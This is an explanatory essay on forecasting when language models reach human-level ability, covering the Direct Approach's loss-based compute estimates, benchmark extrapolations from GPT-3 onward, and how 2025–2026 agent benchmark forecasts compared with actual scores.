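A loss crossing is hard to recognise because nothing visible happens when a model passes from 0.61 to 0.59 bits per character. Someone has to run the test, choose a conversion, check for leaked text and decide which models count. Watching for human-level writing instead also requires judgement. Another Metaculus question from 2021, about when a model would write at roughly human level, had a median forecast of June 2024 and was still open after that date. Language models became far more capable by the mid-2020s, so Barnett's broad forecast has held up better than the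 individual crossings. That is only weak evidence for the threshold, since his method would have given different years with a different benchmark.

### Human guessing or the entropy of the text

Shlegeris and colleagues found that people are bad at predicting text, although the phrase "human-level loss" suggests a person's loss on that task. In their first experiment, 60 participants read passages from the web and guessed the next token, seeing the right answer after each guess. They were right in 29% of 18,530 guesses. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, still scored 26% to 32%. Unfamiliarity with tokens may explain part of the gap, which narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words.

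Language models also assign a probability to every token, so the second experiment estimated human perplexity. Nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities, but people can compare two candidates. If h(x) is the probability that a person gives to token x, and y is the correct token, then

h(y) = 1 / Σ [h(x)/h(y)]

where the sum runs over all tokens, because the probabilities add up to 1. The researchers showed 54 people the true next token beside one generated by GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, and asked how likely each was to be correct. They collected 1,640 comparisons and estimated the sum from these samples, assuming that all participants shared the same probabilities. The estimated human perplexity was higher (worse) than that of GPT-2 small.

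This second result is less secure than the first. Participants could choose among only 11 probabilities, some found the scoring confusing, and poor calibration raises perplexity sharply. However, the sampling method tends to underestimate loss, which makes the human scores look better. Shlegeris and colleagues think some people might beat models of this size with enough practice, but that even the best are very unlikely to beat much larger ones.

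In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen (2026) attribute the models' advantage in predicting text to memory. A child has encountered at most about 100 million words by the age of 12, whereas Llama 3 trained on up to 15 trillion. Models also retain obscure facts and recall exact words from many pages earlier. Writing well requires neither ability, because a writer needs only one sensible continuation and doesn't have to weigh all the plausible ones as a predictor does.

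If the threshold is how well people guess upcoming text, models crossed it around 2019, when people still wrote far more coherent text than GPT-2. A forecast based on that crossing would have dated human-level language years too early.

Barnett replied that this was a different quantity from the one he had used, which was the entropy of the text. Shannon had used his subjects' guesses to estimate that entropy, not to measure their skill at guessing. If so, the experiments don't undermine the forecast, but "human level" is a misleading name for the milestone. By Barnett's own account, a model whose loss equalled the entropy would technically be superhuman. The entropy is also uncertain, and a model could match human writers well before reaching it.

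He also proposed testing whether a judge can reliably tell a long passage by the model from one by a person. Shlegeris and colleagues objected that this resembled the approach of Shen and colleagues and measured writing quality rather than prediction. But writing quality is more relevant to a forecaster interested in what models can do, and Barnett later built a method that connects it to loss.

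## Epoch's Direct Approach: a date from the Chinchilla loss law

Barnett's 2021 forecast assumed that a model reaches human level when its loss equals the entropy of text. Under the Chinchilla law no model can do this, because loss approaches its irreducible value, E, without reaching it. In a 2023 post, *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, Barnett moved the target to a small distance above E. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, worked out how small that distance has to be. Epoch AI, where both worked, calls the method the Direct Approach.

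The milestone is *transformative AI*, meaning AI that, if widely deployed, would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra made the best-known earlier estimate of the compute this would take, using "biological anchors" such as the human brain and evolution. Barnett and Besiroglu wanted an estimate based on measurements of language models. For their forecast, they assumed a model would be transformative once it could write scientific papers that an expert could not tell from real ones.

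### From loss to a length of text

Let p be the probabilities with which people produce text and q the probabilities that a model assigns. The model's cross-entropy on human text then splits into two parts:

H(p, q) = H(p) + D_KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the text. D_KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of ln(p/q) over human-written text. It is the extra loss caused by the difference between the model's probabilities and the true ones. The Chinchilla law also has a fixed part and a part that shrinks with scale, so Barnett and Besiroglu treat the fixed part, E, as the entropy and the reducible loss, L − E, as the KL divergence per token.

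The same quantity determines how quickly a reader can tell whether a human or the model wrote a text. An ideal judge who knows both p and q starts from even odds and adds ln(p/q) to a running total after reading each token. If a human wrote the text, the total rises by L − E per token on average, though a single token can lower it. The judge stops when 90% sure either way, which happens when the total reaches ln 9, about 2.20, or falls to −2.20. The statistician Abraham Wald studied tests of this kind in the 1940s.

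A judge who stops at 90% confidence is right nine times in ten, so on human text the average final total is 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 = 1.76 nats. Dividing by the average gain per token gives the expected length of the test:

tokens needed ≈ 1.76/(L − E)

For Chinchilla itself, the published constants give a reducible loss of about 0.25 nats, so the ideal judge would need only seven tokens. People need far more. Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the result by a *slowdown factor*, s, the number of times more text a human expert needs than the ideal judge. They call the resulting length the model's *k-performance*:

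k = 1.76·s/(L − E)

The factor s may mean that a human judge gives each clue only 1/s of the weight it deserves, or that the judge notices only one clue in s. Both interpretations lead to the same average length.

Wald's test assumes independent samples, but the words in a text are not independent. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore model language as stationary and ergodic. Roughly, they assume that its statistics do not change over the course of a text and that one very long text is representative of all texts. The average evidence per token then approaches the KL divergence over long passages, so the formula still holds approximately.

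The Direct Approach assumes that a model whose output is indistinguishable from that of humans is as competent as they are. If a model played chess worse than a grandmaster, a good judge could use its mistakes to identify it. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves to identify a model, the model should play about as well as a grandmaster, since the vast majority of games are shorter than that. But a model can be competent without imitating people, as when a program plays Go superbly in a style that no human would use. Imitating people may therefore be harder than matching their ability, so the compute needed for imitation is an upper bound on the compute needed for competence. The bound applies only to the kind of text that the law describes, so indistinguishability from ordinary web pages would establish only the competence of the people who write them.

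### A worked example

For a paper of 5,000 tokens and a slowdown factor of 50, the ideal judge must need 100 tokens, which requires a reducible loss of 0.0176 nats. With the published exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, the compute-optimal reducible loss is about 1,070·C^(−0.154), so reaching 0.0176 nats takes 1.5×10³¹ FLOP, about 30,000 times the training compute of Grok 4. If compute grew fivefold a year and algorithms did not improve, developers would reach that level 6.4 years after Grok 4.

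The answer is sensitive to the length of the text. Since k is proportional to C^0.154, C is proportional to k^6.5, so a text ten times as long takes 10^6.5 (about three million) times as much compute. That adds 9.3 years at the same growth rate.

Nobody knows the right length, k, so Barnett and Besiroglu averaged guesses from Epoch staff, which put the 15th percentile at 3,129 tokens and the 85th at 141,714. This 45-fold range corresponds to about 11 orders of magnitude of compute. For the slowdown factor, the same percentiles were 9.85 and 289, which corresponds to another 9.6 orders of magnitude. A higher slowdown factor lowers the compute requirement because a less perceptive judge is easier to satisfy.

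If the two guesses are independent, the middle 90% of the resulting distribution covers about 23 orders of magnitude. Barnett and Besiroglu had criticised Cotra's estimate for spanning more than 20. Their better argument for the new method is that experiments could narrow its range, whereas models based on biology usually make no testable predictions about intermediate milestones.

Barnett narrowed the range informally by asking how long a text Chinchilla could write coherently. A slowdown factor of 10 gives Chinchilla a k-performance of about 70 tokens, the length of a tweet, and a factor of 50 gives about 360 tokens, the length of a short blog post. Someone who thinks Chinchilla could write a coherent tweet but not a coherent blog post should choose a factor between 10 and 50. Barnett used this kind of reasoning to reach a central estimate of 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and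 a "reasonable hard upper bound" of about 10⁴⁰.

### The dates

Epoch AI's interactive model turns the distribution of compute requirements into a distribution of dates. Each simulation draws a requirement and records the year when projected effective compute passes it.

Epoch AI first made two adjustments. An early version of the calculation gave a probability of about 12% that transformative AI already existed, so Epoch AI shifted the distribution to reflect that it did not exist at 10²⁵ FLOP, the scale of the largest training run at the time. Then, because the method yields an upper bound, it reduced each requirement's distance from 10²⁵ FLOP on a logarithmic scale to five-sevenths of the original, which turns 10³⁵ FLOP into about 10³². Epoch AI chose this fraction because it judged that the bound is probably no more than a few orders of magnitude too high.

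With default inputs, the model gives a median arrival date of 2029 for transformative AI, with a 10th percentile of 2025 and a 90th percentile of 2084. The probability of arrival is 57% by 2030 and 85% by 2050. Epoch AI presents these figures as an extrapolation of trends, not as its authors' considered view.

Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute ran an earlier version with inputs from a 2022 tournament, in which 80 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) and 89 experts predicted, among other things, spending on AI and algorithmic efficiency. The compute requirement stayed the same in every run.

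| | Epoch AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Yearly algorithmic progress, in orders of magnitude | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Spending on the largest run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Median year | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Probability by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |

Spending growth accounted for more of the 29-year gap than any other input. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, while computation per dollar improves by only 27.5% a year under the default setting in a later Epoch AI model. Spending on the largest runs must therefore have grown much faster than any range in the table, including the tournament forecasts and Epoch AI's own. In October 2023 Epoch AI raised its growth rates for both spending and algorithms.

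The tournament's participants did not believe the dates that their inputs produced. With those inputs, the model gave a probability of transformative AI by 2070 of 53% for superforecasters and 65% for experts. When asked directly, superforecasters gave a median of 3.75% and experts gave 16%. Differing definitions explain part of the gap. The survey question was about a year in which the world economy grows more than 15% beyond its previous peak, whereas in the model, transformative AI arrives once enough compute exists to train it. But the gap is too large for pessimism about budgets to explain. Many participants must also have doubted the compute requirement, or that such an AI would transform the economy soon after its arrival.

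### The corrected Chinchilla fit

The forecasts so far use the original Chinchilla constants. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues raised E from 1.69 to 1.82 and the data exponent β from 0.285 to 0.366, while the size exponent α barely changed. The Chinchilla paper had added to the original error by rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a model trained on 10¹¹ tokens.

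A higher E delays a milestone set at a fixed loss, but it brings the Direct Approach's milestone forward, because that target is set as a distance from E. Raising the estimate of E puts existing models closer to it. Chinchilla's reducible loss falls from 0.25 nats to 0.16, so the ideal judge needs 11 tokens to identify the model instead of seven. The refitted curve is also steeper, so a text ten times as long takes 10^5.6 times as much compute instead of 10^6.5. The table applies both sets of constants to the worked example, with the years again counted from Grok 4 at fivefold growth.

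| Length and slowdown factor | Published constants | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 tokens, s = 50 | 10^31.2 FLOP (6.4 years) | 10^29.1 FLOP (3.4 years) |
| 50,000 tokens, s = 50 | 10^37.7 FLOP (15.7 years) | 10^34.7 FLOP (11.5 years) |
| 5,000 tokens, s = 10 | 10^35.7 FLOP (12.9 years) | 10^33.0 FLOP (9.0 years) |

Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* reports a similar change in the full forecast. The group reran the method's Python notebook with the corrected constants. The median requirement fell from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP, the median date moved from 2054 to 2044, and the probability of transformative AI by 2030 rose from 10% to 19%. Besiroglu and colleagues had excluded five unusual training runs from their fit, and putting them back made the dates much earlier still.

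The notebook's original median of 2054 was already two decades later than the interactive model's default at the time, 2033. Convergence Analysis suspected that the two versions used different guesses for k and the slowdown factor. In its experiments with the interactive model, multiplying the range for k by ten moved the median from 2033 to 2057, and narrowing the slowdown factor to between 2 and 5 moved it to 2076.

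*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested how the original Chinchilla conclusions respond to perturbations and found that the advice on dividing compute between model size and data is robust. But the Direct Approach depends on how far the loss is from its floor, which a developer doesn't need to know to divide compute correctly.

### An estimate of the slowdown factor

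Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to measure the slowdown factor. Volunteers would reveal a text word by word and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it, with rewards for speed and good calibration. The researchers would compare how many words the volunteers read with how many the ideal judge would need.

Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, pointed out that the ideal judge in this design needs the probability that a human would write a given phrase, which nobody can calculate if the phrase is missing from the corpus. He suggested asking people to tell two language models apart instead, since the probabilities from both can be calculated exactly.

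Liu also made a rough estimate of the slowdown factor from existing data. In the online game *Human or Not?*, people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. They saw about 30 to 50 tokens from their partner and were right 60% to 70% of the time, which corresponds to 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token. One of the bots ran on GPT-4, for which the Chinchilla law gives a reducible loss of 0.14 nats per token. Dividing this loss by the evidence people extracted per token gives a slowdown factor between 5 and 14.

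This is weak evidence because the game mixed several models, and Liu had a compute estimate only for GPT-4, whose loss he inferred from a law fitted to other models. Following instructions also differs from continuing web text, so a chatbot's reducible loss on web text may be a poor measure of how human it seems in conversation. Still, the estimate lies near the bottom of the range Epoch's staff guessed. Lowering the factor from 50 to 10 multiplies the compute requirement by about 36,000 under the published exponents, as the last row of the table reflects.

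Using a factor of 10, Liu calculated that GPT-4 could pass for human over about 150 words. A 4,000-word paper is 27 times as long and would take two billion times as much compute. Given an assumed cost of $10 million for GPT-4, that much compute would cost about 200 years of world GDP. Liu concluded that the first artificial general intelligence will not be a scaled-up GPT. Epoch AI reached much earlier dates from the same law because it projected cheaper hardware and better algorithms, while Liu held both constant. The two results are compatible if a system built after decades of algorithmic progress no longer counts as a scaled-up GPT.

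### Objections and replies

The most damaging objection is that E may not equal the entropy of language. A commenter on Barnett's post argued that E is only the loss that one architecture, trained in one way on one dataset, would approach in the limit, and that another architecture would have a different E. Barnett agreed that E and the entropy could differ. He replied that they should be equal if the class of models is broad enough, but he saw reason to think that real models would not reach the entropy, because they can take only a limited amount of earlier text into account.

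If the Chinchilla E is even 0.05 nats above the true entropy, every model on the curve retains at least that much KL divergence, however large it grows. The ideal judge then never needs more than 35 tokens, and a human judge with a slowdown factor of 50 never needs more than about 1,760, so no amount of compute would produce a 5,000-token paper that passes. The original and corrected values of E differ by more than 0.1 nats. Liu's comparison with other estimates suggests that E is instead too low, since the original value converts to about 0.54 bits per character while most of the others cluster around 0.8. But nearly all of those are upper bounds, and Liu suspected that the conversion from tokens to characters explains much of the gap.

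Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, called the approach elegant and recommended publication. However, he described E as a "dangling parameter" that researchers can estimate only by fitting the law's other constants. He expected most of the uncertainty to come from whether scaling laws continue to hold, and wanted the paper to say more prominently that its result is a conditional forecast of an upper bound. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that both the law's form and its constants are uncertain, but consider k a larger source of uncertainty.

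Sempere also objected to the slowdown factor. He argued that people who know they update too slowly could correct for it, and that real judges probably also misread evidence for one side as evidence for the other. The first objection applies to a judge who gives clues too little weight, but less to one who misses them, because a judge can't correct for a clue without knowing which side it favored. The second objection is more serious, because a judge who often updates in the wrong direction does not behave like a slower version of the ideal judge.

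His third concern was rare but obvious giveaways, like the malformed hands in some AI-generated pictures. The formula assumes that the judge's certainty stops very near 90%, but one blatant mistake can raise it from 50% to almost 100%. The average final total is then more than 1.76 nats, so for a given reducible loss the model's text goes undetected for longer than the formula implies. The formula therefore overestimates the compute requirement, which is at least consistent with an upper bound.

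Other objections concern the choice of scientific papers. The Chinchilla law describes internet text, and one commenter suggested that training on data that does produce human-level reasoning might follow a quite different law. Barnett agreed and said he had no data on how training on scientific tasks scales. Another commenter noted that training on more material unrelated to science could lower the overall loss without improving scientific ability. Another objection was that significant papers go beyond everything published before them, so a model that is good at imitating past papers may only be good at rephrasing known results. Barnett answered that he was trying to measure how hard it is to train a model to think reliably over long sequences, and that GPT-3.5 could already write original poems.

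A paper is also much shorter than the work that produced it. One commenter compared it to a physics equation, which fits on one line but requires its discoverer to keep many things in mind. If k should be the length of the reasoning rather than of the paper, the required compute rises steeply. Science also needs experiments, and Barnett conceded that a model able to reason at human level might not transform the economy immediately. He called his assumption that it would do so "questionable" and thought the method would most likely turn out to be useless for forecasting transformative AI, though he considered the existing alternatives probably worse.

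### Tests since 2023 and Epoch's later model

Barnett and Besiroglu suggested checking the method on games by calculating the compute bound for human-level tic-tac-toe, chess and Go and comparing it with the compute developers needed. The comparison would also indicate which values of k are reasonable. Liu's calculation from chat data is the closest thing to an empirical test of the method so far, but it addresses only the slowdown factor.

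Developments in AI have made the bound less informative. Reinforcement learning, by design, moves a model's output away from imitating human text. Models have completed day-long software tasks without anyone having to show that their code was indistinguishable from a human's. These developments are consistent with an upper bound, but they mean useful abilities can arrive well before the bound is reached.

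Epoch AI switched off the controls on its interactive model in March 2024. The page still lists the old exponents, although Epoch AI had indicated it would adopt the corrected ones.

Epoch AI's later economic model, *GATE* (2025), keeps effective compute as the main driver of AI capabilities but takes the amount required from Cotra's biological anchors. According to its documentation, the default requirement for AI that can automate every task is 10^36.5 FLOP, with a range from 10³³ to 10⁴¹. Barnett and Besiroglu both contributed to the model. The default is close to the 10³⁶ that the Direct Approach notebook gave with the original Chinchilla constants, and about 300 times the 10³⁴ it gave with the corrected ones. *GATE* also lets developers substitute run-time compute for training compute, by up to 2.5 orders of magnitude by default. The Direct Approach has no equivalent, because the Chinchilla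 law relates loss only to model size and training data.

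## Dates from benchmark accuracy

A forecaster can define the milestone as a benchmark score and use loss only as the proxy in a two-stage fit, which avoids having to decide which loss counts as human level. A detailed forecast of this kind appeared soon after GPT-3.

### Finnveden's extrapolation from GPT-3

OpenAI's GPT-3 paper reported benchmark scores for eight models of different sizes. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), Lukas Finnveden used those scores to estimate how much more compute models would need to reach near-perfect scores.

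Finnveden plotted the scores against held-out loss instead of model size. OpenAI had trained all eight models on 300 billion tokens, which was more than was efficient for the small ones. The small models were therefore unusually good for their size, and a curve against size would have understated the gains from making models larger. Using loss avoids this problem if two models with the same loss do equally well on tasks, whatever mix of size and data produced that loss. Finnveden called this his crucial assumption.

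He grouped the benchmarks into 11 categories, such as translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic. He then corrected the scores for chance and scaled them so that the best possible result was 1. He estimated that best result as about 5% above human scores where those existed, and guessed it for translation.

In OpenAI's average, which counted each benchmark equally, progress seemed to accelerate towards the largest model. Much of that acceleration came from arithmetic, which had 10 benchmarks, compared with a mean of about 4.5 per category. Counting each category equally made the acceleration much less sharp.

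Most categories improved roughly linearly as the logarithm of the loss fell, but three did not. Scores on arithmetic and word scrambling (puzzles with shuffled letters) stayed flat in the small models and then rose fast. Finnveden thought these tasks were narrow enough to become easy once a model had learned the method. The third was ANLI, which asks whether a statement is consistent with a passage, and only the largest model had begun to improve on it. People wrote ANLI's questions in rounds, each time looking for ones that a model trained on the earlier rounds got wrong.

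Finnveden extended the trends with both straight lines and sigmoids (S-shaped curves). He excluded all three outliers from the linear extrapolations and ANLI from the sigmoid ones. He expected the lines to give dates that were too early for scores above 90%, and the sigmoids to be too pessimistic if anything.

To convert loss into compute, Finnveden had to choose between two laws that Kaplan and colleagues had published. One gave the lowest loss for a given amount of compute, and the other gave the loss for a given model size and amount of data. Beyond about a trillion parameters they contradict each other, because the first law predicts that a model can reach a given loss with less compute than it would need for a single pass through the data the second law requires. Finnveden used the second. Another set of constants from the same paper would have raised his compute estimates by a factor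 of two to five, which would delay the forecast dates by up to a year if compute grows fivefold annually.

He concluded that near-optimal scores would take at least three orders of magnitude more compute, costing around $1 billion at 2020 prices. He thought five to six orders of magnitude would more likely than not be enough, costing $100 billion to $1 trillion. Better software, partly offset by possible data shortages, might reduce this to $10–100 billion, and cheaper hardware over the following five to ten years might reduce it further to $1–10 billion.

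Finnveden gave costs instead of dates. If compute grows fivefold a year from GPT-3's level in mid-2020, it will have increased by three orders of magnitude by late 2024, and by five to six between mid-2027 and the end of 2028. If better software reduces the compute needed by one order of magnitude, the later range moves 17 months earlier.

He expected a model with near-optimal scores to be easy to adapt to tasks in customer service, personal assistance and research assistance, but probably not to automate most human work. None of the benchmarks tested long-term planning or the ability to come up with new scientific ideas, so his forecast was a poor guide to when models would have those abilities.

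### A new loss law and two new models

Finnveden later wrote two posts on how the extrapolations were holding up. The first, *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), added PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens. Google had not reported a comparable loss, so he inferred one from its parameter and token counts.

PaLM's average score was on the trend fitted to GPT-3. It scored above the curve for SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language tests, and below the curves for question answering, sentence completion and the Winograd tasks, which ask what a pronoun refers to. Its ANLI score improved a great deal, as a sigmoid would suggest. But PaLM came two years after GPT-3, and Google reported improvements to its methods, so a score on the old trend was arguably a little disappointing for the compute used.

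The Chinchilla paper, published a few days earlier, showed that developers could reach a given loss with less compute. One commenter overlaid the two sets of curves and estimated that 10²⁵ FLOP would now do what had previously taken 10²⁷. If compute grew fivefold a year, that would bring a milestone forward by almost three years. Finnveden agreed that benchmark milestones should arrive sooner but disputed the calculation. It did not account for the contradiction between Kaplan's laws, and the two papers' loss values were not comparable because they were measured on different text that was tokenized differently.

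The same discovery pushed back the dates in forecasts that fix the number of parameters. One of Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors is based on the size of a neural network comparable to the brain, and a network of a given size needs more data under the Chinchilla law than under Kaplan's. When Finnveden updated his copy of her model, the median compute requirement for this anchor rose by about 2.5 orders of magnitude, equivalent to 3.6 years of fivefold annual growth.

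In 2023 he worked around the mismatch in units by converting each GPT-3 model's reported loss. He used Kaplan's law to find the smallest model and dataset that would give that loss, then put those numbers into the Chinchilla law to get a reducible loss. The conversion alone made the predicted progress faster, before he added any new scores. On the converted graph, an average of 90% was about one order of magnitude of compute away and 95% about three. If compute grew fivefold a year from May 2023, the average would reach 90% in late 2024 and 95% in September 2027, nearly three years later.

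The 2023 update also added PaLM 2, which was roughly on trend, and GPT-4. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size, so Finnveden used an outside estimate of 2×10²⁵ FLOP and assumed compute-optimal training. GPT-4 beat the trend on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions. It fell short on WinoGrande, a larger Winograd-style test, and on DROP, which combines reading with arithmetic. It matched the trend on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene.

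GPT-4's average score on the four benchmarks was on trend, although Finnveden would have expected better algorithms and fine-tuning to put it above the trend. Four nearly saturated benchmarks are a weak test of a forecast that used more than 20. OpenAI had not reported GPT-4's scores on the others, so nobody could use the full set to check whether near-optimal scores were as far away as he had calculated.

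### OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4

OpenAI made its own forecast of a task score before GPT-4 finished training. The task was HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python programming problems, and the forecast used only models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the fitted law as

−mean[log(pass rate)] = α·C^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that pass the tests. The mean is taken over problems, and α and k are positive constants. This is the direct law of Krajewski and colleagues, with the logarithm taken for each problem before averaging.

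Averaging the logarithms of the pass rates and exponentiating the result gives their geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary mean unless all the problems are equally hard. If a model solves one problem in 90% of attempts and another in 10%, the benchmark score is 50% but the geometric mean is 30%. Converting a forecast of mean log pass rate into a benchmark score therefore requires a further assumption about how difficulty varies across problems.

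Fitting the logarithm of the pass rate also requires a pass rate above zero on every problem, because the logarithm of zero is infinite. OpenAI kept only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It excluded the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them.

The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate. Predictions for four of the other five groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 scored below the forecast on the easiest group. The report also says that some abilities remain hard to predict. For example, GPT-4 reversed the trend on one task where larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones.

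A thousandfold increase in compute takes more than four years at the current growth rate, so this was a long extrapolation. It was also an easier problem than dating a milestone, because OpenAI knew how it would train GPT-4 and how much compute it would use. The exclusions matter most for high thresholds. The 149 remaining problems make up 91% of HumanEval, so a model could solve all of them and still miss a 95% milestone.

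An outside forecaster had less information. *Retrospective on 'GPT-4 Predictions' After the Release of GPT-4* reviews a prediction that GPT-4 would score 79.4% on MMLU, the academic exam, when the record was 75.2%. The forecaster estimated GPT-4's loss and converted it to an MMLU score with a straight-line link function, assuming no significant algorithmic advances. GPT-4 scored 86.4%. The predicted improvement over the record was less than half the actual one, even though the loss forecast was fairly accurate, according to the retrospective.

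### Six ways to forecast a score

By 2025 developers rarely disclosed training compute or loss, so Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues looked for methods that could work without them. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compares six methods. Two directly fit a sigmoid from either release date or training compute to the benchmark score. The other four work in two stages, fitting a straight line from date or compute to a proxy and then a sigmoid from the proxy to the score.

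One proxy was PC-1, the first principal component of a table of benchmark scores. It is the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. The other was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers. An Elo rating has meaning only relative to the ratings of other models, but it has no maximum, while PC-1 stops rising once models have saturated all the benchmarks it combines.

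The backtest used 38 models and six benchmarks from a public leaderboard. Pimpale and colleagues divided the models into four groups by release date, then predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. They scored the full methods only on *frontier* models, those that had set a record for their date or level of compute. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points.

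| Method | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The proxies helped when the input was the release date. When the input was compute, PC-1 helped slightly but Elo made the forecast much worse, so the backtest doesn't show that forecasting in two stages is better in general. There were few frontier models, and some test periods lasted only two months. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that this gives little evidence about longer forecasts, although they forecast almost two years ahead.

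They chose the route from release date through Elo, although it came second, because Elo ratings were available for almost all frontier models. They used it to forecast scores on three benchmarks for *agents*, models that use software tools to work through a task. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports and other issues from Python projects, and Cybench consists of problems from professional hacking competitions. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that 0 matches the starting solution and 1 matches human experts.

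An agent's score also depends on *elicitation*, the work that goes into its prompts, tools and surrounding program (the *scaffold*). Pimpale and colleagues tested 17 models on the first two benchmarks with a simple scaffold that offered two command shells and a file editor. With this scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 62.2% with the best public scaffold. The researchers therefore made a low-elicitation forecast from their own runs and a high-elicitation forecast that added the scores on public leaderboards. For RE-Bench they had only METR's results, which came from runs with little elicitation.

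The forecast date for reaching 90% on SWE-bench Verified is March 2026 with high elicitation and January 2028, almost two years later, with low elicitation.

### How the forecasts fared

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* lists the best scores at the end of 2025, which can be used to check the high-elicitation forecasts and the RE-Bench forecast. The closest match for the low-elicitation SWE-bench Verified forecast is a leaderboard that gives every model only a command shell and a basic loop of reasoning and acting. gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 led this leaderboard with 76.8%.

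| Benchmark and elicitation | Forecast for January 2026 | Score reached | Milestone | Forecast date | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, high | 87% | 80.9% | 90% | March 2026 | April 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified, low | 54% | 76.8% | 90% | January 2028 | by September 2026 |
| Cybench, high | 66% | 82% | 90% | December 2026 | by April 2026 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.13 | 1 | December 2026 | by end of 2025 |

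Only the high-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench Verified overestimated the score, but its date was almost exactly right. That date, in March, would have seemed much too soon in early February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%, no better than the previous year's record. Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, according to a comment on *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes "a striking leap in scores" on many benchmarks.

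The low-elicitation forecast missed by 23 points. Pimpale and colleagues had expected simple scaffolds to trail the best ones by 33 points in January 2026, but the gap was about four. They had warned that their data came mostly from models whose progress depended on pretraining, and that models trained to reason at length before answering might improve faster. Faster improvement in reasoning models probably explains much of the miss, because these models can plan, test and retry without a scaffold for those steps.

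By September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% with a similarly simple scaffold and about 1.1 million tokens per problem, within the 2 million limit that Pimpale and colleagues had set. Elicitation still affects results. Scores rose significantly when Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page moved to a better scaffold and higher token limits in February 2026. Simon Willison also pointed out that a leaderboard with one prompt for every model does not measure the quality of each developer's own tools.

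On Cybench, the best score was 16 points above the high-elicitation forecast and 27 points above the low-elicitation forecast of 55%. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* lists Mythos Preview at 100% in April 2026. The 90% milestone was therefore reached at least eight months earlier than the central forecast, at the early edge of the 95% interval (April 2026 to April 2029).

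AI systems reached the expert level on RE-Bench about a year earlier than forecast. The 95% interval for the forecast date, from August 2025 to May 2033, was so wide that it ruled out very little. The score of 1.13 also came from only five of the seven tasks, so it is not fully comparable with the benchmark used in the forecast.

Human forecasters did about as well on two of the benchmarks and much better on the third. In a survey by the AI Digest, the 421 respondents' median forecasts for the end of 2025 were 88% on SWE-bench Verified, 62% on Cybench and 1.1 on RE-Bench. Some respondents who explained their Cybench forecast doubted that companies would publish high scores on a test of hacking ability, a factor that no fitted curve includes.

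*AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, forecast faster progress in software, with a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The best score by then was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The jump in April 2026 took the record past 85%, about nine months later than forecast.

### Saturated and replaced benchmarks

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score so close to its maximum that it can no longer separate them. Estimating the maximum is difficult, as SWE-bench Verified showed in 2026.

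In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) noted that the top score on the benchmark had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To see whether the models or the benchmark was responsible, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, mostly tests that required a particular implementation or checked for features missing from the problem description. One problem, for example, could be passed only by creating a function with a name that was not in the description.

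That makes about 82 flawed problems out of 500, which suggests a ceiling near 84%. Evidence from Epoch AI suggested a slightly higher ceiling. In its own runs, 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model, and it cited estimates that 5% to 10% were faulty. Mythos Preview reached 90% six weeks after OpenAI's audit appeared. A curve fitted with a ceiling of 84% or 87% would have implied that no model would ever reach that score.

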